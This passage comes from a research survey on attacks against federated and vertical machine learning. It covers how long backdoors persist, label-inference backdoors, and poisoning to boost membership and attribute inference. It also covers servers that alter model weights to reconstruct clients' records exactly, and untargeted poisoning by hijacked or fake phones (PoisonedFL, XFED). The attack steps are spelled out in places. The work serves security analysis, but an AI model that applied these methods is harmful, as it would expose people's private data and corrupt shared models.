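An attacker can, however, gain more influence than a single client normally has. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' object-recognition experiments, an attacker who used model replacement with 1% of participants did as well as one who poisoned the data of 20%. In a word-prediction test with about 80,000 users, eight attackers were enough to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. In a federation of ten companies, a single participant is already 10% of the clients, and the lone attacker in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments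 succeeded at that size by scaling up its update.

This difference matters for threat models. A client that only falsifies its data can count as passive in the cryptographic sense, and the evidence suggests it often fails to plant a backdoor alone. Clients that multiply their updates often succeed, but they count as active if the protocol prescribes the training.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Attackers may stop taking part, and honest training can then remove the backdoor. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran several attacks under the same conditions to see how long the backdoors lasted. The server used plain averaging, and the attacker controlled 10% of clients. The attack began after the global model had converged and ran for 300 rounds, and the honest clients then trained for another 300. The table gives average success over the last 30 rounds of the attack, followed by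 the number of later rounds in which success stayed above 50%.

| Attack | Objects: success | Objects: rounds survived | Handwriting: success | Handwriting: rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern of pixels | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Pattern divided among attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Unusual inputs ("edge cases") | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL, optimised trigger | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
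| IBA, optimised trigger | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

A survival of 299 rounds means the backdoor lasted to the end of the experiment. In the three cases with a survival of zero, average success was already below 50% when the attack ended.

The two best-performing attacks adjust their triggers to exploit the current model's weaknesses. Such triggers fooled the model on the object photographs up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. Some of the attacks' success, and probably some of their persistence, therefore comes from ordinary weaknesses in the classifier rather than from a planted behaviour. Dao and colleagues also found errors in published attack code. The original A3FL program produced pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker after they corrected this.

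Honest training is more likely to remove a backdoor if it often changes the weights the backdoor uses. If a model has learned to label green cars as birds, honest clients' data will include some green or nearly green cars, and training on each one pushes the model back towards the right answer. Honest training doesn't correct the model in this way when the trigger is rare. In the word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied, 94% of the weights represented individual words, and of these, clients changed only the weights for words they had used. Backdoors tied to common sentences disappeared sooner than those tied to unusual ones, but even a fairly weak one worked for more than 20 rounds after a single attack.

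Attackers have since become better at making backdoors last. *SPA* (2025) reports a backdoor, planted by three clients in a window of 100 rounds, that kept a success rate above 90% for about 900 more rounds. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds, and their backdoor remained effective during honest training while two older kinds gradually faded. CollaPois lost about 1% of its success in 40 rounds, compared with 40% for model replacement. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which concerns surveillance systems, adds that a declining backdoor can settle at a lower but still useful success rate instead of disappearing.

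A backdoor that fades may still last long enough for the attacker. If a group of hospitals trains a model once and installs the final version, an attacker who acts near the end of training has no reason to worry about later rounds. Persistence matters more for a phone keyboard that keeps learning for years. An attacker may also want the backdoor to disappear after use. Alam and colleagues developed a way to remove it with further malicious updates while preserving main-task accuracy, leaving the server less evidence to find.

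### A party without labels

In vertical learning, the attacker may hold only some of the features and none of the labels, and there may be no averaging to dilute the attack. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) gives the example of a bank that improves its credit-risk model with data from an online retailer, where only the bank knows who repaid a loan.

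In the simplest version of their system, each party that holds features turns them into one score per class. The party with the labels adds up the scores, converts the totals into probabilities $S_j$, and sends back a gradient whose entry for class $j$ is

$$g_j = \begin{cases} S_j - 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is the true class} \\ S_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the true class has a negative entry in the gradient, so the attacker can read the label from it. Suppose the probabilities for three classes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first class is correct. The attacker receives $(-0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$. If the record carries the trigger and the attacker wants the model to predict the third class, the attacker replaces this gradient with $(0.2,\ 0.5,\ -0.7)$ and trains its own part of the model on the replacement. It uses the real gradients for all other records, which preserves accuracy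 on the main task.

The label party can hide the labels by adding its own trainable layers. Liu and colleagues found a way around this for an attacker who knows one record from the target class. The attacker copies the gradient it receives for that record, multiplies it by ten, and uses it for every triggered record. It also sends random values for triggered records during training, so the label party's layers can't learn to correct them. The attack failed on images of handwritten digits split into upper and lower halves, but worked on photographs whose text tags the attacker held.

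In the photograph experiment, the trigger was one text feature, present in 102 of 40,000 test records. Even if the backdoored model got all 102 wrong, the backdoor itself would lower overall accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. In the experiments, accuracy on the main task stayed high for a reasonable range of multipliers.

The retailer in the example may not mind losing even that quarter of a point, since the bank, not the retailer, uses the predictions. However, the retailer also supplies scores after training, whenever the bank assesses a customer. In the simplest version, it could distort a prediction by sending a false score then, without having planted a backdoor. A backdoor would help mainly if the retailer wanted its later scores to come from the agreed model.

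### What a participant gains from a backdoor

If $c$ is close to zero, the condition $G > wc + pL$ becomes roughly $G > pL$. Wanting an accurate model no longer deters the participant, but the gain $G$ must still be worth the risk of exposure. This requires that other people rely on the model, that the trigger appear in their inputs, and that the wrong answers benefit the participant.

Those conditions are easy to imagine for a product with many users. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor to complete "buy new phone from" with a particular company's name, and suggest that a backdoor could insert advertisements. They also imagine a car's road-sign model that classifies a certain billboard as a stop sign. Both triggers occur without further action by the attacker. Many experiments with high success rates instead use pixel patterns, which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding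 Collaborative Learning*, consider much less practical in collaborative learning because the attacker would have to alter honest clients' images.

Among organisations, the clearest motive is competition. Suppose several banks train a credit model together, and one plants a backdoor that approves applicants with an unusual combination of features. The attacking bank rejects these applicants by hand, while its rivals lend to them. The benefit to the attacker depends on how often the trigger appears. As an illustration, assume that the backdoor lowers accuracy by 90 points on triggered applications and by 0.9 points on ordinary ones, the average loss in the language-model experiments. Assume also that the bank values its own accuracy 2.5 times as much as its rivals' errors, the ratio from the taxi-firm example for fairly similar services. Its own loss then matters as much to it as a loss of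 2.25 points for its rivals. The rivals already lose 0.9 points on ordinary applications, so the attack is worthwhile only if triggered applications lower their overall accuracy by more than roughly another 1.35 points. For that, the trigger must appear in more than about 1.5% of the rivals' applications. A smaller share would be enough if a bad loan costs much more than an average mistake, or if the backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary applications.

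It is much harder to see why small hospitals that don't compete would plant a backdoor. None of them benefits when another misses a tumour because of a sticker, and a hospital that wants a model suited to its own patients would do better to exaggerate an honest update. Han and colleagues say that attacks on federated learning are infrequent in practice. A lack of motive or a lack of means could explain this, but a successful backdoor is also the kind of attack that people are least likely to notice.

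## Can a participant or a server learn more private data by deviating?

Participants and servers can both learn more by deviating, but the gain varies greatly. A participant that adds a few falsified records to its training data can learn far more about a chosen person than one that only observes. A server that alters the model it sends out can recover a client's records exactly. A client that sends false updates to slow training gains much less and also ruins the model.

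In the condition $G > wc + pL$, the gain $G$ is now the value of other people's data, and $c$ is the loss of accuracy that the deviating party accepts to get it.

### Making an ordinary record stand out

A training record affects a model's behaviour most visibly when it doesn't fit the rest of the training data. If a model has trained on thousands of photographs of ships, one more changes almost nothing, so the model's behaviour gives little sign of whether that photograph was in the training set. But when someone has mislabelled a photograph of a bird as a cat, the model will confidently classify it as a cat only if it trained on that photograph.

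*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can turn an ordinary record into an outlier by adding mislabelled copies of it to the training data. The attacker needs the victim's own copy to change the model's output on that record as much as possible. Correctly labelled copies would not help, because they would make the model confident about the record whether or not the victim also held it.

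The effect is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record by majority vote among the $k$ most similar training records. Take $k = 3$, and suppose an attacker knows a patient's record and its correct label, "ill", and wants to know whether a clinic used it for training. The attacker contributes one copy labelled "ill", one copy labelled "healthy" and one near-copy labelled "healthy", then queries the finished model with the patient's record. If the clinic didn't use the record, the three nearest neighbours are the attacker's own, and "healthy" wins two to one. If the clinic did use it, the clinic's exact copy displaces the near-copy, and "ill" wins two to one. As long as no other record is closer than the near-copy, the model's output shows with certainty whether the clinic used the record.

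Mislabelled copies affect neural networks in much the same way as they affect models that classify by vote. For one photograph of a ship, a normally trained model's confidence in the right label was 99.99% to 100% if it had trained on the photograph and 99.98% to 100% if it hadn't. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% if the model had also trained on the original and 0% to 2.4% if it hadn't, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the original was in the training data.

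### What a few falsified records achieve

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on 250 of the colour photographs that Zhang and Ye also used. The attacker compared the target model's confidence on each photograph with that of similar models, about half of which had trained on it. Tramèr and colleagues then adapted the method to other secrets. To infer a missing fact about a person, the attacker adds mislabelled copies of their record with each possible value of that fact. To extract a number from a language model, the attacker adds the text that precedes the number, followed by a string of zeros.

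| What the attacker wants to know | Falsified records per target | Result without them | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a photograph was in the training set | 8 | 7% of members found | 59% of members found |
| Whether a person in demographic data is a woman | 16 | 1% of women found | 30% of women found |
| Whether such a person is unmarried | 16 | 4% of unmarried people found | 18% of unmarried people found |
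| A six-digit number in a text | 64 | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |

In the first three rows, the attacker wrongly flags 0.1% of the other cases. Eight copies of a photograph made up about 0.03% of the training data, and the 64 pieces of text about 0.3%. Tramèr and colleagues put the improvement at one to two orders of magnitude for attacks that can falsify less than 0.1% of the data.

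Some of these results depend on strong assumptions. The drop to 230 guesses requires an attacker who can choose the text before the secret number. An attacker who only knows that text gains less. The average information leaked rises from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, and each extra bit halves the number of guesses. For marital status, an attacker who accepts more than 5% false alarms would do better to ignore the model and guess from the person's other characteristics.

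The attack on photographs is more robust. A similar picture of the same object works nearly as well as the exact one. The attacker also doesn't need comparison models. With 16 copies and a single confidence threshold for every photograph, it still found 43% of members, compared with 0.1% using that threshold without poisoning. But it has to use the same wrong label on every copy, because a mixture of wrong labels made the attack worse than no poisoning.

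The records that had been safest lost the most protection. Among the 5% of photographs that were hardest to detect, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. The share hardly changed for the easiest 5%, because the ordinary attack already found 73% of them. A patient therefore can't rely on an unremarkable record for protection if a participant targets it.

Attacking all 250 photographs at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled images in total, lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%. An attacker interested in one person needs only a handful of those images, so the loss would presumably be too small to notice. Even an attacker that wants an accurate model for itself would therefore have almost no reason not to attack.

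### When one party supplies half the data

An attacker with a large share of the data can expose everyone else's records without choosing targets in advance. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with two parties holding 12,500 photographs each. The dishonest party poisoned the training data by giving all its photographs the same randomly chosen label, which made nearly all the honest party's photographs look like exceptions. When the attacker found half of the honest party's records, its false-alarm rate was 3% with poisoning, compared with 24% without it.

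Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 people, ten of whom are in its partner's data, and the attack works as well as it did on photographs. To find five of the ten, the hospital would wrongly flag about 238 people without poisoning and about 30 with it. Even 30 false matches are too many for the hospital to be sure about any one person, but the shorter list of possible members is far more useful.

This attack must reduce the shared model's accuracy much more than the targeted one does, because for nine of the ten kinds of object, the model is trained on as many examples with the attacker's label as with the right one. But the attacker keeps its own correctly labelled photographs and can train a private model on them, so it loses at most the benefit of collaborating. A party that joined only to look at its partner's data doesn't need that benefit.

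Unlike the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues on MPC training, this one involves only false data, so even a maliciously secure protocol wouldn't stop it.

### A guarantee is a ceiling

These results contradict any general claim that a client who deviates learns nothing extra. In *PRECAD*, for which Gu and colleagues made that claim, differential privacy preserves a version of it. Let $t$ be the share of members that an attack flags and $f$ the share of non-members that it flags. Applied to the attacker's verdict, the definition of differential privacy says that

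$$t \le e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$$

This holds for every dataset, including one full of mislabelled copies. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly flag at most 0.27% of members, whatever it contributes to training.

With $\varepsilon = 8$, however, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is almost 3,000, so the inequality rules out almost nothing at that false-alarm rate. An honest but curious client would normally learn much less than the guarantee allows, because most records aren't unusual. Poisoning can't raise this limit, but it can bring the leakage from a particular record closer to it. A deviating client may therefore learn more than an honest one even when the guarantee holds.

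Melis and colleagues point out that differential privacy for single records limits membership inference but doesn't stop an attacker from inferring a property shared by many records, such as that most of a clinic's patients come from one district.

### Clients that interfere during training

In *Truth Serum*, the attacker contributes data once and then only queries the finished model, whereas a client in federated learning sees every global model during training and can react to each one. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists model poisoning as the active attacker's strategy in federated learning and data poisoning as the strategy against centrally trained models.

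An attacker commonly uses gradient ascent to find out whether another client holds a particular record. The attacker trains the model to do worse on that record, sends the result to the server, and checks the model's error on the record after the next round. The error falls if another client holds the record, because that client's training corrects it, and tends to stay high otherwise.

The mixed-loss attack of Melis and colleagues was an early active attack for inferring properties of another party's data. In their test, two parties trained a model to recognise gender from photographs, and the attacker wanted to know when a particular person appeared in the other party's pictures. The more weight the attacker gave to recognising that person in its training loss, the better it detected the batch that contained them. They didn't try the active attack with more than two parties. It also had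 little room to improve on their passive attack in some cases. When the property was wearing sunglasses, for example, the passive attack already ranked every batch with the property above every batch without it.

A more ambitious attacker tries to reconstruct the other clients' data. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, call it a "maliciously curious" client. It works alone, knows nothing about the others' data, and proceeds as follows:

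1. It subtracts one global model from the next to get the clients' combined update.
2. It generates made-up images for every client and calculates the combined update that they would have produced.
3. It adjusts the images until the calculated update matches the real one. Because it doesn't know how the server combines updates, it tries several rules.
4. It sends the server a false update, so that the model stays poor.

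The last step helps because the updates of a badly trained model generally reveal more about the data behind them. Once a model fits its data well, each new batch changes it less. Yue and colleagues tested three kinds of false update in a federation of ten clients, with small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. The model's final accuracy fell sharply in every case:

| What the curious client sends | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing |
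|---|---|---|
| Its honest update | 81.4% | 72.5% |
| Random numbers | 68.5% | 56.6% |
| An update trained on images with a planted pattern and wrong labels | 57.3% | 59.4% |
| Its honest update with the sign reversed | 48.1% | 46.7% |

The client's gain is modest. After ten rounds, reconstructed images were between 1% and 11% more accurate with the planted pattern than with passive observation, depending on the pictures and on how the model's weights were initialised. Reversing the sign generally worked better. But a passive client could gain more by choosing a better reconstruction method. At the start of training, with no false updates, the method Yue and colleagues developed had an error 29% lower on digits than an older one. A passive client can also attack in the first few rounds, when every model is poor.

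So a participant's own need for an accurate model is a real deterrent to this attack. A hospital that wants to use the model would give up a lot of accuracy for slightly sharper pictures. The attack makes sense mainly for a participant that doesn't value the model, or one that wants to keep spying on data that arrive late in training.

Defences against poisoning don't reliably remove the privacy risk. When the client reversed its updates, one filter for suspicious updates raised accuracy on clothing from 45.6% to 60.9% but made reconstruction easier than with no defence. Yue and colleagues suggest that filters can help the attacker by discarding some clients' updates, which leaves fewer updates to separate. In the same test, taking the median of the updates restored almost as much accuracy and made reconstruction harder.

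### What a server can recover without cheating

In plain federated averaging, the server receives every client's update separately, so it starts with a much better view than a client. Sometimes it can read a record directly from the update. Consider a neuron in the model's first layer that multiplies the inputs $x$ by weights $W$, adds a number $b$, and passes the result on only if it is positive. For a single record that activates the neuron, the gradients are

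$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e$$

where $e$ measures how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's output. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, the complete record.

With several records, the division yields a mixture of them. Suppose a clinic trains on two patients, described by age and blood pressure: (40, 120) with $e = 2$ and (70, 150) with $e = 1$. Ignoring a common factor, the gradients add up to (150, 390) and 3, so the server calculates a 50-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 130. Neither patient has these values, although they look plausible.

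According to *No More Guessing*, which reviews these attacks, a passive server could recover exact inputs this way from batches of one image in 2021. Later methods work on batches of about 200, but only if a batch has fewer records than each record has input values. Images with thousands of pixels easily meet this condition, but a table with 20 numerical columns limits the server to batches of fewer than 20 people. Other passive attacks, such as that of Yue and colleagues, search for inputs that would reproduce the update. Their results degrade sharply on large photographs when a batch exceeds 256.

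### What it can recover by altering the model

A server that chooses the model's weights can use them to separate the records in a batch. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), Boenisch and colleagues set the weights so that some neurons would respond to only one record in a batch, though the method is inaccurate for records with few inputs. Diana and colleagues later replaced it with a systematic search that recovered up to 1,024 large photographs from one batch in ten rounds.

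The search is simple in the two-patient example. The server gives two neurons weights that depend only on age, and sets $b$ so that one responds to everybody over 30 and the other to everybody over 50. It sets the later layers so each patient has the same $e$ at both neurons. The first neuron again produces (150, 390) and 3. The second responds only to the older patient and produces (70, 150) and 1. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves (80, 240) and 2, and dividing by 2 gives (40, 120), the younger patient's exact record.

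With more records, the server uses many neurons to cut the data into thin slices, then cuts each non-empty slice again in the next round. The older search couldn't distinguish a slice with one record from a slice with two that lay close together, so it produced convincing mixtures like the patient of 50. In the attack from *No More Guessing*, the server tests for this by changing the later layers between rounds, which changes every record's $e$. If a slice holds one patient, the old and new results are multiples of the same record, such as 2 × (40, 120) and 5 × (40, 120). If it holds both patients, their proportions in the result change. For example, changing their $e$ values from 2 and 1 to 1 and 3 turns (150, 390) into (250, 570), which is not a multiple of the first result. The test is correct with probability 1, provided the records in a slice aren't combinations of one another.

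On a client with 2,048 records of personal income data, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and confirmed them all in the twelfth. The older search needed 20 rounds, even with inside knowledge of how close together the records were. After four rounds, it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

| Server | Kind of attack | Size of batch |
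|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | Exact, 2021 | 1 image |
| Follows the protocol | Exact, 2024–2025 | Up to about 200, and fewer than the inputs per record |
| Follows the protocol | Approximate, large photographs | Quality falls sharply above 256 |
| Alters the model | Exact, 2025 | Up to 1,024 large photographs in 10 rounds |
| Alters the model | Exact and confirmed, 2026 | 2,048 income records in 11 rounds |

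The experiments used different data and models, so the rows show only roughly how much an attacker gains by deviating. For tables of personal data, the difference is between recovering a handful of records and recovering a client's entire dataset. The 2026 result relies on conditions that favour the attacker. The client computes one gradient over all its data, the model's first layer is fully connected with 1,000 neurons, and the client trains on whatever it receives. *No More Guessing* leaves systematic testing against privacy protections to future work.

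### Attacks on a single fact

A server can also cheat even when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, in *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, consider a server that knows everything about a person's record except one sensitive fact. The server trains one neuron to react positively to the record if the fact is true, negatively if it is false, and hardly at all to other people's records. It then inserts the neuron into the global model. After the clients have trained the model, the server infers whether the fact is true from the direction in which the neuron's weights moved.

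On photographs of celebrities, the attack scored about 80% or more for all six facts tested, and above 90% for the best, on a scale where 50% is chance. It did no better than chance for people outside the training data, so the information came from the clients' training. Results were much weaker on a second dataset, of phone users' decisions about app permissions. The attack scored above 70% for only a few facts, and it did slightly better on the training data than on other data for only one of them.

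Deviating doesn't always help this much. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024) found that an older passive attack guessed people's gender correctly 71% of the time when the model predicted a category. When the model predicted a number and the client had more than 256 records, the attack did no better than random guessing. An active version, in which the server keeps sending a client's previous model back to it, did only slightly better.

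They argue that the older attacks looked in the wrong place, and that the server should try to obtain the model that fits one client's data best. For linear regression they prove why. If $E$ is the model's mean squared error on the client's data and $\theta_s$ is the weight of a yes-or-no fact, an attacker who knows everything else can infer that fact correctly for at least this share of the records:

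$$1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

An inference can be wrong only where the model's error is at least half of $\theta_s$, and when $E$ is small, few records can have an error that large. With $\theta_s = 2$, reducing $E$ from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the share of records guaranteed to be inferred correctly from 75% to 90%. But the server may not need to deviate to achieve this. If a client uses all its data at every step of a linear regression, a passive eavesdropper can calculate the client's best-fitting model exactly. For other kinds of model, Diana and colleagues propose an attack by an active server.

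### Why the server's interest in a good model doesn't prevent this

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that a rational operator can be trusted, but their argument assumes that the server will end up with the same model it sends out. The server can instead keep a copy of the good model, send out an altered one, read the private data from the replies, discard those replies and continue from the copy. It doesn't have to build a private substitute, as Zhang and Ye's attackers did.

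A server that deviates to learn private data wastes only a few training rounds. The attack in *No More Guessing* takes 12 rounds, and typical phone applications train for 500 to 10,000, so the server loses at most about 2.4% of them. If the server can send different models to different clients, it loses even less, because it can attack one client while the others train normally.

Gomes and colleagues show that the model may recover from an attack even when the operator keeps no copy. Performance fell to about the level of random guessing in the round of the attack, but on the celebrity photographs it recovered fully after a few rounds of ordinary training. On the phone data, recovery from the stronger attack took at least ten rounds and was only partial on new data. An operator can therefore usually get both an accurate model and its clients' data. The remaining deterrent is the risk that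 a client will test the model it receives and notice the sudden drop in performance.

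## What of attackers who never need the trained model?

Ruining a model costs nothing to someone who will never use it. Several kinds of people can control a client, or the data it trains on, without wanting the result. For them $w$ is zero in the condition $G > wc + pL$, and the own-accuracy argument has no force. Two deterrents remain: the expected penalty $pL$, and the cost $K$ of getting control in the first place. Sabotage then pays if

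$$G > K + pL$$

The best reason to disregard such attackers is that $K$ is high. Even a strongly motivated attacker can do little if they can reach only a small fraction of the clients.

### Who they are and what they gain

Someone who has hijacked phones with malware could work for a competitor of the company training the model. *Back to the Drawing Board* points out that a service provider gains an advantage if a competing service's accuracy drops by even a few points. It also notes that anyone able to run such an operation has easier ways to make money, such as password theft, advertising fraud or ransomware. The income the attacker passes up is part of $K$.

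An attacker who runs fake clients doesn't need to break into anything. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes an attacker who simulates Android phones on a laptop and enrols them in the federation. The attacker aims to make the model perform so badly that its owner abandons it.

A supplier of tainted data never takes part in training. Bi and colleagues give the example of a spammer who sends messages subtle enough that recipients don't mark them as spam, so their phones train the shared spam filter to let such messages through. The spammer gains from the filter's loss of accuracy. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) mention activists, companies and politicians who want recommendation systems to promote their views or products. An honest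 account holder can have the same motive.

An insider at a member organisation may have a grudge or have taken a bribe. For example, a hospital technician who corrupts the hospital's updates makes its diagnoses worse, which harms the hospital and its patients rather than the technician. A worker paid per contribution wants the fee and may never see the finished model.

| Attacker | Possible gain | What a worse model costs the attacker |
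|---|---|---|
| Hijacker of devices | Payment from a rival service, or disruption | Nothing |
| Operator of fake clients | Disruption of the service | Nothing |
| Insider | A bribe or revenge | Little, since the employer bears the loss |
| Supplier of tainted data | Spam gets through, or a product gets recommended | Nothing, and often it is the aim |
| Paid worker | A fee without the work | Only the fee, if someone rejects the update |

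### The case that attackers control very few clients

Early research on untargeted poisoning commonly assumed the attacker controlled 20% or more of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2021 paper from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that this was unrealistic. Google's Gboard, for example, had about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control 250 million phones.

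The study assumed that an attacker could falsify the data on at most 0.1% of clients and the updates from at most 0.01%. The limit for updates is lower because changing them means defeating the phone's operating system, while an attacker can enter false data through the ordinary app. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or rent or build a network of infected phones. It would also have to evade anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app.

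At these shares, and with plain averaging, the study's introduction reports the following accuracies:

| Task | No attack | False data on 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs of objects | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The figures for handwriting are uncertain, because the results section of the same paper gives losses of about 5 points for false data and 2 for false updates. When the server limited the size of each update, or used a more elaborate filter, no attack at these shares caused a loss of more than about a point. The study concluded that federations of phones are highly robust in practice, even with plain averaging, which was then the only rule working applications used.

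The paper's evidence is much stronger for servers that limit updates than for plain averaging. It describes a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service, and two of the losses in the table are larger than that. Its accuracy measure also favours the defender, because each figure is the best accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that trained well and then collapsed would still score well, but an operator could recover the earlier, better version only by testing every version and keeping the best.

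The results for false data probably overstate the danger. Each compromised client in the handwriting test held 20,000 falsified examples, while an ordinary client had about 20. When compromised clients held at most 100 times the ordinary amount of data, the losses on handwriting and photographs were negligible.

### A federation of a million phones

The same percentage of compromised clients can mean very different things in simulated and real federations. In the handwriting test, training lasted 500 rounds, and the server chose 50 of 34,000 clients in each. With 0.01% of clients compromised, the server would choose one only about once every 200 rounds, so the model had time to become accurate before an attacker first took part.

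Suppose instead that a federation has a million phones and the server picks 1,000 at random in each round. If a share $m$ of the phones is compromised, a round includes $1{,}000\,m$ of them on average, and the chance that it includes at least one is about

$$1 - (1-m)^{1000}$$

| Share compromised | Phones | Cost at $25 each | Average number in a round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
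| 0.01% | 100 | $2,500 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $25,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 10,000 | $250,000 | 10 | Almost all |
| 5% | 50,000 | $1.25 million | 50 | All |
| 20% | 200,000 | $5 million | 200 | All |

At 0.1%, then, the attacker needs 1,000 phones and has one in a typical round. *Back to the Drawing Board* found that, with plain averaging, a single client can prevent any further learning by sending an enormous false update, and that choosing more clients per round therefore makes such attacks worse. In rounds of 1,000, even an attacker with 100 phones would have one chosen about once every ten rounds.

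With a limit on the size of each update, one client in a round of 1,000 can move the average by at most a thousandth of the limit, a shift small enough for honest clients to correct. An attacker who controls 200 of the 1,000 clients (20%) can move it by up to a fifth of the limit in every round.

The costs in the table cover only the phones, not the engineers or the work of avoiding detection. Still, a small company could afford 100 phones for $2,500. The low percentages are most convincing for a service like Gboard, where 0.01% means 100,000 phones. In a federation of 10,000 devices, 0.01% is a single phone, and its owner can tamper with it without hijacking anyone else's.

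In 2024, Bi and colleagues chose less strict limits of 5% of clients for false data and 1% for false updates. They trained detectors for spam and for Android malware with 200 simulated phones, 20 in each round. False data lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 points. False updates lowered it by at most 1.52 points, or 0.09 once the server discarded extreme values. But the three attacks that produced the false updates were designed to get past filters, so they keep their updates fairly close to those of honest clients. An attacker facing plain averaging doesn't need to do this and could probably lower accuracy by more than 1.52 points.

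### Can false data do as much harm as false updates?

An attacker who can only falsify data is easier to imagine than one who rewrites updates, so it matters how much weaker the first is. *Back to the Drawing Board* argues that false data cannot produce every possible update. For example, if part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers, its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but a client that writes its own update can enter a value of a million.

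Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, for one class of models, this restriction makes no difference to where training can end up. In their setting, each user has a personal model $\theta_n$ and everyone shares a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

where $D_n$ is user $n$'s data and the second sum pulls the personal models and the global one towards each other. The global model settles at the average of the personal ones. Suppose nine of ten users have so much data that their models stay at 0, and the tenth wants the global model to be 1. The tenth user invents a large dataset that fits a model of 10. Training gives that user a personal model of about 10, and the average becomes 1. In general, if an attacker could steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients that settle down over time, then some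 false dataset brings it as close to that target as the attacker likes.

False data are also easier for a malicious user to justify. The user can show the data, prove every calculation was correct, and insist that the opinions in them are sincere. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that if the model learns which words count as abusive, excluding unusual users may mean excluding a minority's view.

The proof requires loss functions without separate local minima, which excludes most neural networks, and it assumes that a user who supplies enough data will get the personal model those data describe. In the example, a lone attacker among a million users would need data that fit a model of one million, which would be hard to present as sincere. The result weakens the claim that false data are inherently harmless, but it doesn't contradict the small losses measured on neural networks in large federations.

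### Newer attacks with more clients

In a 2025 conference paper, Xie and colleagues reported that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out. In late rounds, more than a third of the numbers in a false update had the opposite sign from the round before. Their opening test of these older attacks used one fake client for every five real ones. Pushing a weight up by 0.1 in one round and down by 0.1 in the next has no net effect, but 1,000 pushes of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 100. Their attack, PoisonedFL, therefore picks a random direction for every weight at the start and keeps to it. If the global model stops moving in those directions, the attack treats this as a sign that a filter is removing the false updates, and the fake clients send smaller ones. Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL defeated eight defences, often reducing the model to random guessing.

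*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each hijacked phone works alone. Many earlier attacks require the phones to exchange information in every round, usually through a command server that firewalls can detect and investigators can shut down. In XFED, each phone trains the model normally, then pushes the result backwards by a distance it estimates from how far the global model has moved in recent rounds. This keeps the false update within the range that filters tend to accept.

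Mouri and colleagues tested both attacks on shopping records with 10,000 simulated clients, of which the server chose 100 in each round. The attacker controlled 20% of them:

| How the server combines updates | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to XFED | Points lost to PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1% | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| Median | 72.4% | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| Multi-Krum (averages the updates most like one another) | 74.8% | 40.2 | 41.4 |
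| SignGuard (compares patterns of plus and minus signs) | 74.7% | 72.8 | 4.6 |
| FLTrust (compares updates with one from the server's own clean data) | 74.2% | 2.9 | 3.6 |

PoisonedFL did far less damage here against some defences than its original results suggest. XFED defeated every defence in the table except FLTrust. A server using SignGuard still lost 22.5 points to XFED when the attacker controlled 5% of clients.

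Mouri and colleagues explicitly disagree with the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real federations. Their experiments don't settle the matter, because they never tested attacks with fewer than 1% of clients compromised. In a federation of a million phones, the 5% attack needs 50,000 infected devices and the 20% attack needs 200,000. They also didn't test the simple limit on update size that did well in 2021. XFED does change the estimate of $K$, since malware that needs no command server is cheaper to run and harder to shut down. But experiments on aggregation can't show whether it could reach 5% of a federation's phones, because that depends on how malware spreads.

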